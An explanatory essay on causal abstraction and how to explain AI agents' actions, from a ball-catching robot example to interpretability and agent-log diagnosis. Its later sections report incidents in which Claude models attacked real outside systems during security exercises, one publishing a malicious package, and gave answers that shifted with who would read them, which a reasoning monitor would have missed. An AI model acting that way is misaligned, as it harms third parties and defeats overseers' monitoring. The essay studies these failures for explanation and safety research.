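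### Two routes to the same answer

Beckers and Halpern describe each level with a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for working out the value of each. The *context* is the set of facts fixed outside the model. An intervention on a variable overrides its rule. A translation, τ, turns every low-level state into a high-level state and determines which high-level intervention, ω(i), matches a low-level intervention i.

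The high-level model is faithful if it makes no difference whether we intervene first or translate first. We can intervene in the low-level model, see what happens and translate the result upward. Or we can translate the intervention upward and carry it out in the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same high-level state:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. Here M_L(u, i) is the state in which the low-level model ends up, M_H does the same job for the high-level model, and τ_U translates the context.

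For the ball-catching robot, the low-level model needs only two variables, the lock-on time t and whether the robot catches the ball. The ball is in the air for 0.8 seconds and the arm needs 0.6, so the robot catches the ball if t + 0.6 ≤ 0.8. The light is part of the context. In a simulator, an engineer can set t to any value without changing the light.

Two candidates for a high-level cause of the outcome are "saw the ball in time", meaning the tracker locked on by 0.2 seconds, and "saw the ball", meaning it locked on at some point during the flight.

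| Lock-on set to | What the robot does | "Saw the ball in time" | "Saw the ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | hand arrives at 0.75 s: catch | yes | yes |
| 0.35 s | hand arrives at 0.95 s: miss | no | yes |
| never | arm stays still: miss | no | no |

"Saw the ball in time" passes because the high-level rule, that the robot catches the ball if it sees it in time, gives the right outcome for every lock-on time. "Saw the ball" fails because lock-on at 0.15 seconds and lock-on at 0.35 seconds translate into the same high-level intervention, making the robot see the ball. That intervention can have only one outcome in a given context, but the robot catches the ball in one case and misses it in the other. Beckers and Halpern warn against this kind of merger, using the example of replacing three variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different results.

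An explanation passes only for a particular set of interventions. If the engineer fits the faster arm from the first section, a robot that locks on at 0.35 seconds catches the ball, although by our definition it did not see the ball in time. The engineer could redefine "in time" to mean that the lock-on time and the arm's time add up to no more than 0.8 seconds, but would then have to set both times together. Setting the lock-on time alone would not match any definite high-level intervention, because whether 0.35 seconds is soon enough depends on the arm. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example from physics, in which an object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. The model with the two energies passes if every intervention sets all three quantities at once, but fails if someone can change the mass alone.

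### Tests that are too weak

Beckers and Halpern wanted to tighten *exact transformation*, an earlier definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. That definition lets the modeller choose which interventions to allow, how to match them across levels and how likely each context is. Two unrelated models can then each pass as an abstraction of the other if the modeller fixes a single context for each, allows no interventions, and translates every state of one model into the actual state of the other. Similarly, someone who sees only one missed throw and can change nothing cannot rule out "it missed because nobody was cheering".

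*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a high-level model that passes this weak test even though it has lost a causal link between two of its variables. The connection between the levels is looser when the test covers fewer interventions.

Beckers and Halpern use the mapping between low-level and high-level states to determine which interventions correspond, and they require every high-level state to match at least one low-level state. Their strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. It also requires every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. They expect this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) adopts it.

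### Learning the high-level model

A person has to think of a high-level cause such as "saw the ball in time" before anyone can test it. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds the high-level cause automatically and is meant to explain why a learnt policy succeeds or fails.

While the policy runs, the program adds a small random nudge to each action before the agent carries it out, then records what happens and the rewards that follow. Its high-level model has two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y, which are linearly related. The program learns how to compute Z from the recorded states and actions, and how much each set of nudges should change Z. It adjusts both until the nudges' effects in the high-level model match their recorded effects as closely as possible. To keep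 Z readable, Kekić and colleagues make it a sum of contributions, one for each variable at each moment. A person can then look up which movements raised or lowered Z, and when.

If several quite different Zs fitted equally well, we couldn't call any of them the explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems in which random noise is added to each variable, at most one Z makes the two routes agree exactly, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The proof doesn't establish that such a Z exists, which they show only for a narrower class, and it assumes nudges of every possible size. When the nudges leave part of the range untried, they conjecture that infinitely many Zs could satisfy the program's basic measure of agreement. They therefore added a penalty for Zs with oddly shaped distributions, which helped most when the nudges were small compared with the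 noise. The program found the right Z on ten artificial systems with known answers.

They then applied it to policies for two tasks. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to lift it directly. One policy did better when the pendulum swung clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. For another policy, the program found that turning the motor further in the negative direction late in the episode would help. The recordings showed that this was because the policy sometimes let the pendulum tip over at the top and then had to swing it all the way round again.

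The second task, simulated robot table tennis, is close to the missed catch. An arm with four joints and air-powered muscles returns balls from a launcher. The reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. The learnt Z also marked balls as hard to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. Kekić and colleagues checked this against 400 balls the robot had missed. More had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner.

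The evidence about timing is stronger than the evidence about hard balls, because the program nudged only the robot's actions, not the balls. For the catching robot, the method could likewise show that moving the arm sooner leads to more catches, but it would not test the tracker or the light. It also explains a policy's record over many episodes (for table tennis, 100,000 sets of nudges with 100 episodes each), not why the robot missed one particular ball.

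### An agent that reports on itself

Kekić and colleagues work with the agent as it is. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) instead trained an agent to supply a model of itself.

Researchers often try to find out what an agent believes by training a *decoder*, a program that reads the agent's memory and reports the contents in a form people understand. A decoder can show that information is in the memory but not that the agent uses it. Roy and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report is *correlationally* faithful if we can use it to predict the agent's behaviour. It is *causally* faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match.

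Feeding the report back into the agent as an extra input does not make the report causally faithful. The agent already has the same information in its memory, so it has no reason to learn to use the report. Causal Self-Talk removes that redundancy by sometimes returning the agent's memory to an earlier state during training while letting the latest report through. The agent then needs the report to know what has happened since. Roy and colleagues tried three versions, training the agent to use the report to earn rewards, to rebuild the lost memory, or to act as it would have acted without the loss.

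The test environment is a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with a nonsense tag such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent has to collect the duck with a given tag. The tags have a one-in-ten chance of being shuffled between trials, so the agent has to remember where they are and notice when they move. Its report gives the room where it believes each tag is.

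To test causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a report that placed the wanted duck in a random room, and checked whether the agent went there next. An ordinary decoder can't pass this test, because nothing connects its report to the agent's behaviour. Feeding the report back helped only slightly. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent much more likely to go to the room in the report. The results were weaker when the report was a sentence about a single duck, and in that case the version that rebuilt the memory helped little or not at all.

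The main weakness is that the inserted reports worked only when the researchers also reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode. The experiment therefore shows that an agent follows the report when it has just lost its memory, but not that the report guides an agent whose memory is intact, the kind a user would ask about. Roy and colleagues list the reset as a limitation and suggest training with resets to many different moments. Their agent also reported only beliefs about the ducks, not goals or plans.

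The version trained for reward worked best, perhaps because in this task an accurate report is also the most useful one. Roy and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. An agent could learn to write itself whatever leads to a high score, even if it is inaccurate. A similar doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write before they act.

### Which true explanation is best?

Several explanations of the same event can pass the abstraction test. "The tracker locked on at 0.35 seconds" passes trivially because it leaves nothing out, and "the robot didn't see the ball in time" passes too. Philosophers disagree about whether one is the better explanation.

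In 1992 Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be *proportionate* to its effect. Suppose a pigeon has learnt to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one as well, so the cause is that the triangle was red, and "scarlet" is too specific. James Woodward later put the idea in terms of interventions. We can tell from a well-chosen cause under what conditions the effect would have been different, and it includes no detail irrelevant to those conditions.

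By this standard, the exact lock-on time is too specific to explain the miss, since the robot would also have missed at 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. "It saw the ball" is too general, since it would also be true if the robot had caught the ball. "The tracker didn't lock on within 0.2 seconds" is proportionate. Proportionality is stricter than the abstraction test, which rules out descriptions that are too coarse but allows any amount of needless detail. Which explanation is proportionate also depends on the effect being explained. A user who asks why the hand was 0.15 seconds late needs the exact lock-on time.

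A reductionist can reply that the finer explanation contains the coarser one. Anyone who knows that the robot catches the ball if t + 0.6 ≤ 0.8 can work out that t can be at most 0.2 seconds, and what a faster arm would do. Neither result follows from "it catches the balls it sees in time". On this view, high-level explanations are a convenience for people who lack the details or can't do the sum.

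Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, faces the same challenge about animals. Why explain an animal's behaviour by what it thinks and wants, when chemical explanations rest on wider and deeper principles and can be more precise? Bennett answers that beliefs and wants reveal a pattern that no single mechanism covers. An animal may find food by sight, smell or sound, and get it by running, digging or climbing. "It does what it thinks will get it food" covers all these behaviours, though different mechanisms produce them. It also supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett prefers this answer to two others. He dismisses the idea that chemistry can't explain some of an animal's movements. He grants that we often don't know the chemistry, but relying on that would make beliefs and wants a mere stopgap. He also concedes that each separate movement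 still has a deeper explanation, which is preferable if other things are equal.

This argument also limits when we may speak of beliefs and wants. Bennett's *unity condition* requires that a single account in terms of a goal covers the behaviour and that no single mechanistic rule does. A thermostat fails this condition because its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that one rule covers everything we could explain by saying that it wants the room to be at 68. Bennett concludes that the thermostat has no such want, whereas Dennett treated the choice of stance as pragmatic. A chameleon also fails if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement accounts for every catch. The condition is a matter of degree, and it depends on what mechanisms exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

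The pattern must also be more than a coincidence. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. The generalisation is true, but it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. For the same reason, an animal's many mechanisms for getting food need a common explanation. Bennett accepts evolution, a designer's intention, or the animal's ability to learn from experience.

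The catching robot had a designer, but it may not meet the unity condition, because one tracker, one planning step and one kind of arm movement produce all its catches, much as in the chameleon. On Bennett's account, "it was trying to catch the ball" is therefore a doubtful explanation, even if the robot is a BDI agent with that goal in its memory. This seems too strict, because if an engineer replaces the stored goal with "wave to the visitor" and the robot waves, the intervention has shown that the goal affects what the robot does. Bennett's condition is more useful for a learnt policy in which nobody can find a stored goal. If a robot with such a policy caught balls with either hand, stepped sideways for wide throws and trapped fast ones against its chest, the goal would explain what these catches have in common, which a description of their separate mechanisms would not.

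The reductionist is right about a single throw when the user has the details and can use them. But to predict what the robot will do next, the user needs to know what the throws have in common, which the user can't learn from the details of one throw.

### Same outputs, different workings

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learnt. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network which handles new cases well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps that lead from input to output. On this view, researchers should extract that explanation rather than invent another that happens to fit.

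An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) at each layer. Suppose two robots catch and miss the same balls. One predicts where its hand can meet the ball and sends its hand there, while the other keeps steering its hand towards the ball's current position. An explanation based on a predicted meeting point is behaviourally faithful to both robots but explanatorily faithful only to the one that makes the prediction.

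Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must trace causes step by step rather than appeal to a purpose. "It was trying to catch the ball" is the wrong kind of answer for this field, even when it is true. They also accept that no explanation is best for everyone, since someone who must guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. Low-level findings may not add up to a higher-level account, just as it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

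Their definition leaves open how to translate between a step in an explanation, such as "the ball is going left", and the network, which has only a long list of numbers. Somebody has to do this before the two can match.

### When the translation does the work

Geiger and colleagues describe how to test whether a high-level explanation matches the mechanism with an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a researcher thinks that one group of activations in a ball-catching robot's network represents the point where the hand will meet the ball. The researcher runs the network on a ball thrown to the left, but replaces those activations with the ones from a throw to the right. If the hypothesis is correct, the hand moves right. Researchers can measure how faithful the high-level model is by the share of such swaps that turn out as it predicts.

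Networks often spread a concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts. Researchers therefore translate the activations into new variables, make the swap in those variables and translate back. They usually use linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a perfect translation exists between any network and any algorithm for the task the network performs, so the test is uninformative unless the translation is restricted in some way. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that it can still lead to any possible output. Sutter and colleagues consider both realistic, though they note exceptions.

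A catching network with random weights scrambles the camera image but may not lose any of the information in it. A powerful enough translation can unscramble the image, compute where the ball is going, and rewrite the activations so that the arm moves as the high-level model predicts. The network then passes the test, although the translation has done all the relevant computation.

Sutter and colleagues produced such results with language models. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the one that hasn't just appeared as the giver. With a flexible translation, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. It could also match, less closely, the two smallest trained models, which had never learnt the task. In a different task,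 certain information seemed to become hard to manipulate in a small network's third layer when the translations were linear, but this difference between the layers disappeared with flexible translations.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it will work on new cases. The translations failed when the researchers tested them on names that had not appeared in training. Linear translations also tracked the largest model's progress in learning the task much more closely than the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to prefer linear translations. They recommend linear translations only where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the translation's accuracy against its complexity.

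Maxime Méloux and colleagues, whose work Sutter and colleagues cite, show that many different algorithms can match the same network. This is a further problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think that the explanation inside a network is unique.

The abstraction test is still useful despite these results, but a pass means little unless the researcher has limited the translation in advance and tried it on new inputs. Repeating the search on an untrained network also helps. If the explanation passes there too, its success comes from the translation. The explanation of the missed catch is safer in this respect because its translation only compares one lock-on time with 0.2 seconds, which leaves no room for hidden computation.

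## Can agents built from language models be explained by levels?

To explain an ordinary neural network in words, somebody has to translate its activations. An agent built from a language model, by contrast, usually writes out what the task is, what it plans to do and why before it acts, and the software around it can save that text. A user who wants to know why the agent did something can read it, but the text can sound like the agent's reasons even if it had no effect on what the agent did.

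### What there is to cite

Suppose a language model runs the ball-catching robot. It writes a plan before the throw and operates the camera tracker and the arm through two *tools*, which are programs it starts by writing a command. Someone explaining the miss could cite material at four levels.

| Level | In the ball case | What the explainer relies on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task as given | "Catch the ball" | the saved instructions | the model may have taken them to mean something else |
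| Written plan and reasoning | "Find the ball, then move the hand to the meeting point. There is plenty of time." | the text the model wrote | the text may leave out or misstate what led to the action |
| Tool calls | the tracker returns a position at 0.35 seconds and the arm command follows | a log kept by the surrounding software | the log records what happened but not why |
| Activity in the network | activations that represent "too late", if there are any | access to the network and a method for reading it | the method may find things that aren't there |

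Activity in the network produces both the plan and the tool calls, so it is at a lower level than both. It is less clear which level the plan belongs to. A language model's earlier output is part of the input for each new word, so a sentence in the plan may be a cause of a tool call as well as a description of it. But nothing guarantees that the sentence determines the action, whereas programmers build BDI agents so that the stored intention does.

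An explanation at the network level can also miss the cause of an agent's error. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that existing methods for explaining models mostly suit a single output, whereas an agent's errors build up over many steps. A complete account of how the network chose one command could still leave out the mistake forty steps earlier that made the command look sensible.

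Some writers have proposed sorting explanations of language models by Marr's levels (what a device computes and why, by what steps, and in what hardware). The hardware level is the easiest to fill. It includes the chips and the rounding errors that build up because a chip can store a number such as 1/3 only approximately. The other two levels are ambiguous. The model's task could be to predict the next word, to follow instructions, or to do the job a particular user has set. Its algorithm could be the training procedure or whatever procedure the trained network uses. Researchers study the trained network's procedure by, for example, switching off part of the network and seeing which ability disappears. An agent's written plan adds another complication, because it is both a list of steps for the user's task and an input to the network. Someone explaining the agent would have to apply Marr's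 levels twice, once to the agent that follows the plan and once to the network that writes and reads it.

### Reading a long run in layers

A run can produce hundreds of messages, and a developer who reads them in order easily loses track of the plan. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, describe a viewer that summarises a run in three layers. They took the layers from activity theory, a framework for describing human work:

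- The *activity* layer shows each plan the system tried, why it gave that plan up, and which actions in the plan it completed, failed or never started.
- The *action* layer lists the operations that went into one action, with their results.
- The *operation* layer contains the raw log.

These layers follow the order of a goal tree, from ends to means. They cover plans and tool calls but not the network.

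Twelve developers tried the viewer on failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and directs four others. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one run with the layers and 20 minutes on another with only the chronological log. They found an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 without them.

The upper layers helped most with two kinds of failure: bad plans (including bad revisions) and skipped actions, where the system moved on without doing something it had planned. Both are hard to see in a raw log because the plan and the operations that should carry it out may be many pages apart. One participant had not realised before that agents could skip a task.

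Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so the study shows that developers reported more problems but not that they diagnosed the runs more accurately. Developers also agreed with each other more when they used the layers. Three people examined each run in each condition. All three found 58% of the failures with the layers and 20% without. Some of that agreement may come from the viewer, which marks failed actions and stalled progress for everyone who uses it.

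Some of the marks show the agents' own answers when the software prompts them to judge whether they are making progress. One participant checked the lower layers and found that a revised plan had got no further than the old one, although the system had recorded progress. For the missed catch, the action layer would show the tracking and the arm movement as successful, and a developer would have to open the log to see that the times didn't fit.

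### Finding the step that caused the failure

Other researchers use a program to find the failure. For *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs and marked the *critical step* in each, the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Their program, AgentRx, generates checks from the tools' specifications, any rules the agent has to follow and the run so far. For example, if a shop assistant agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, a check recounts them in the shop's data. A language model then reads the run and the list of failed checks, and picks the critical step and one of nine categories of cause.

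| Runs | Median number of steps | Exact step, language model alone | Exact step, AgentRx | Category of cause, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop (τ-bench) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Mixed runs from two older collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |

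The 82.5% figure is less impressive than it looks, because half of those runs had three steps or fewer. The AgentRx columns also combine the best results from several versions of the program. In the cloud-service runs, the version that was best at finding the step used a checklist of causes and none of the failed checks. The language model was GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

Failures in longer runs are harder to explain partly because the language model examining them doesn't read enough of the log. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that a model tends to settle early on a plausible cause. They therefore prompt it three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. They tested this on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They scored the answers by F1, which runs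 from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported causes that were right with the share of true causes the model found. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608, but only to 0.479 when the prompts just told it to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt, so the instruction to search further doesn't always explain the improvement.

The extra prompts lowered accuracy on short logs, with GPT-5.5 falling from 51.6% to 43.7% in a collection with a median length of 2,400 tokens. The model had usually read the whole log already, so the prompts only pressured it to change its answer.

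These figures also depend on what counts as the cause. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure the agent can't recover from, and Raj and colleagues look for the first departure from a correct run. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the failure whose later effects best explain the bad result, which may not be the earliest. Their program found the right step in 22% to 78% of runs, depending on the dataset and the setting.

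The missed catch shows how awkward it can be to name one step as the point of failure. The catch became impossible at 0.2 seconds because the tracker had still not locked on. Nothing happened at that moment, so the log has no entry for it. Anyone choosing a logged step must pick either the throw at 0 seconds, when a catch was still possible, or the lock-on at 0.35 seconds, when it was too late.

### Why a located step is not yet an answer

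Suppose a program correctly reports that the run went wrong when the tracker returned a position at 0.35 seconds. That helps a technician who wants to know which part to examine. It doesn't help a user who asks why the robot swung at nothing, because it leaves out that the model started the arm without checking the time left. The same moment in the log can be explained by the plan, the tracker or the light, and the explainer can't tell from the step number which explanation the user wants.

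Sometimes the explanation for a failed step lies outside the step. In a third of the failed shop runs, Barke and colleagues attributed the critical failure to information missing from the user's request, even though the agent took the step that failed.

A diagnostic program can also report a symptom as the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and planned the rest of the work around it. AgentRx identified the cause as a content filter that blocked the system much later, at step 51. The filter did block the system, but the run had already gone wrong by then.

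In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) go further and test the explanation. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and wrote 536 descriptions of the errors. They found that an outcome reveals little about its cause. In a subset of 961 failures, 264 were labelled "incomplete work", and the program sorted these into 163 groups by cause. For example, one agent kept planning a command without ever issuing it, while others kept researching and never wrote the required file.

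For each failure, the program proposes what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done instead. It then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the condition but change the surroundings. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving its report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result. The program counts the error as general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

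The search had time to test 119 of 239 explanations, and 94 of those had at least three siblings. Of these 94, the error recurred in no siblings for 48, recurred in some for 26, and met the standard for general behaviour for only 20. Most explanations that seemed convincing for a single run therefore did not describe the agent's general behaviour.

This doesn't make the other explanations false, because a real cause can apply to only one task. Recurrence doesn't prove an explanation either, since every sibling task keeps the suspected condition. If the robot misses ten more balls in dim light, the dim light could be the cause, but so could anything else those throws have in common. Testing the explanation also requires repeating the throws in brighter light.

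### Written reasoning as evidence

The most detailed recent measurements of whether written reasoning is faithful come from an inquiry into real incidents. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

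Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that the real targets were part of the simulation, which the models had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and acknowledged that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs solely from what they wrote.

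The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. The researchers compared what the model wrote during the run with how separate copies of it judged the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated the evidence that way for about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question of whether the system was real for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something during the run changed how it interpreted it.

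This result alone doesn't show that the text misreported the model's state, because a biased judgement can still accurately report what the model had concluded. The researchers looked for a mismatch in two other ways.

The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. About 200 actions later, only 15% did, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown. The model acknowledged the possibility in 27% of its answers when promised that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% without that promise. Because its answers depended on who it was told would read them, they are poor evidence of what it believed.

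They also used a tool that turns the network's activations into a paragraph of English. In 234 actions, the model's text referred to the environment as simulated, but for 44 of them (19%) the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable ones (8.2%). Both results suggest doubts that the model didn't write down. Anthropic considers them weak evidence, because the first tool can invent content and the second gives only scores for single words.

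Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But that experience doesn't make the evidence faithful. One of the company's monitoring programs, which reads the reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too would have classed the events as not real, based on the text.

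### Testing rival explanations

A better test is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. The abstraction test in the last section relies on the same idea, and Roy and colleagues did something similar when they inserted a false report to test their duck-collecting agent. Anthropic's researchers restarted the runs from chosen points, edited the evidence or the reasoning, and counted how often the model continued.

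| Model | Explanation | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | it believed the systems were simulated | added signs that they were real | about 45% of replays went ahead, with or without the signs |
| An internal research model | it believed the systems were simulated | began its reasoning with a statement that they were real, a neutral one, or one that they were simulated | it stopped in 100%, 14% and 0% of replays |
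| Claude Opus 4.7 | it believed the attack was allowed | added clues that nobody had authorised it | attacks dropped significantly |

The three models did similar things, but the same kind of explanation fits them differently. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. Its behaviour changed when the clues contradicted that assumption, so the assumption may well be the reason it acted as it did. A sentence about what was real determined what the research model did next, but the researchers supplied that sentence. When the model had to draw its own conclusion from a real company's name, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

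With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its actions did not change. If the belief that everything was simulated had been driving the attack, weakening that belief so much should have made some difference. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

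The researchers tested another explanation, that the model continued largely because it was already under way. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder. This explanation is about mechanism, because an instruction is just as good a reason three turns later, so its declining effect has to come from how the model processes a long run.

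The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident with the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters during tests. Its technical paper, excerpted on Willison's weblog, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. At that stage, the institute was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

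AISI's October paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. One possible explanation is again that the model believed nothing was real. Replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person would test this directly. If the belief was driving the attack, the attack rate should fall.

If the attack rate stayed the same, that would count against the explanation that the model "believed nothing was real". Someone could still defend the explanation by supposing that the model dismissed the statement as part of the exercise, but they would then have to say why such a clear statement had no effect, which the supposed belief doesn't explain.

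In Anthropic's replays, an explicit statement about a network address stopped the original plan. But the reminders showed that the timing of a statement can matter a great deal, so this result doesn't show that Mythos 5 generally stops once it has the facts.

A user who asks why the model attacked a real target should therefore hear something like "It was trying to complete the exercise, and strong signs that the target was real didn't stop it." This answer gives a goal and a tested fact about the model's behaviour, and leaves open what the model believed. It may not be right for newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they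 would behave if they thought the situation was real.

All these replays begin partway through a run that already contains bad behaviour, which may itself encourage more. In Anthropic's longer replays, a language model also generated the outside systems' responses, and language models did most of the scoring. These weaknesses affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons between conditions.

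### Do such agents have reasons at all?

Montese doubts that explanations by purpose are reliable for agents built from language models. Developers train these models to predict the next token rather than to learn what language means. Montese argues that this limits how far we can trust a causal link from input to output when we explain the output by a purpose. On this view, an agent may write "I must finish the task" because similar sentences appear in similar texts, and its next command may follow for a similar reason.

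The fading reminders give this doubt some support, and so do the research model's frequent departures from principles it had stated. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not continue against a real target, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated.

But how a system learnt does not settle what its behaviour now depends on. Opus 4.7 learnt from text too, and it attacked less when clues suggested that it had no permission, as an explanation by reasons predicts. The goal of completing the task also passes a version of Bennett's test. Over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 met one obstacle after another and kept trying different means to the same end. The goal shows what these attempts had in common, which a description of each attempt would not.

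It therefore makes more sense to doubt particular reasons than to doubt all of them. An engineer could test the sentence "There is plenty of time" in the robot run by a language model by adding a line, just before the arm command, that states how much time is left before the ball passes. If the arm now stays still when the ball is out of reach, the robot swung because it had misjudged the time. If the arm still swings, the explainer shouldn't offer that sentence as the reason.
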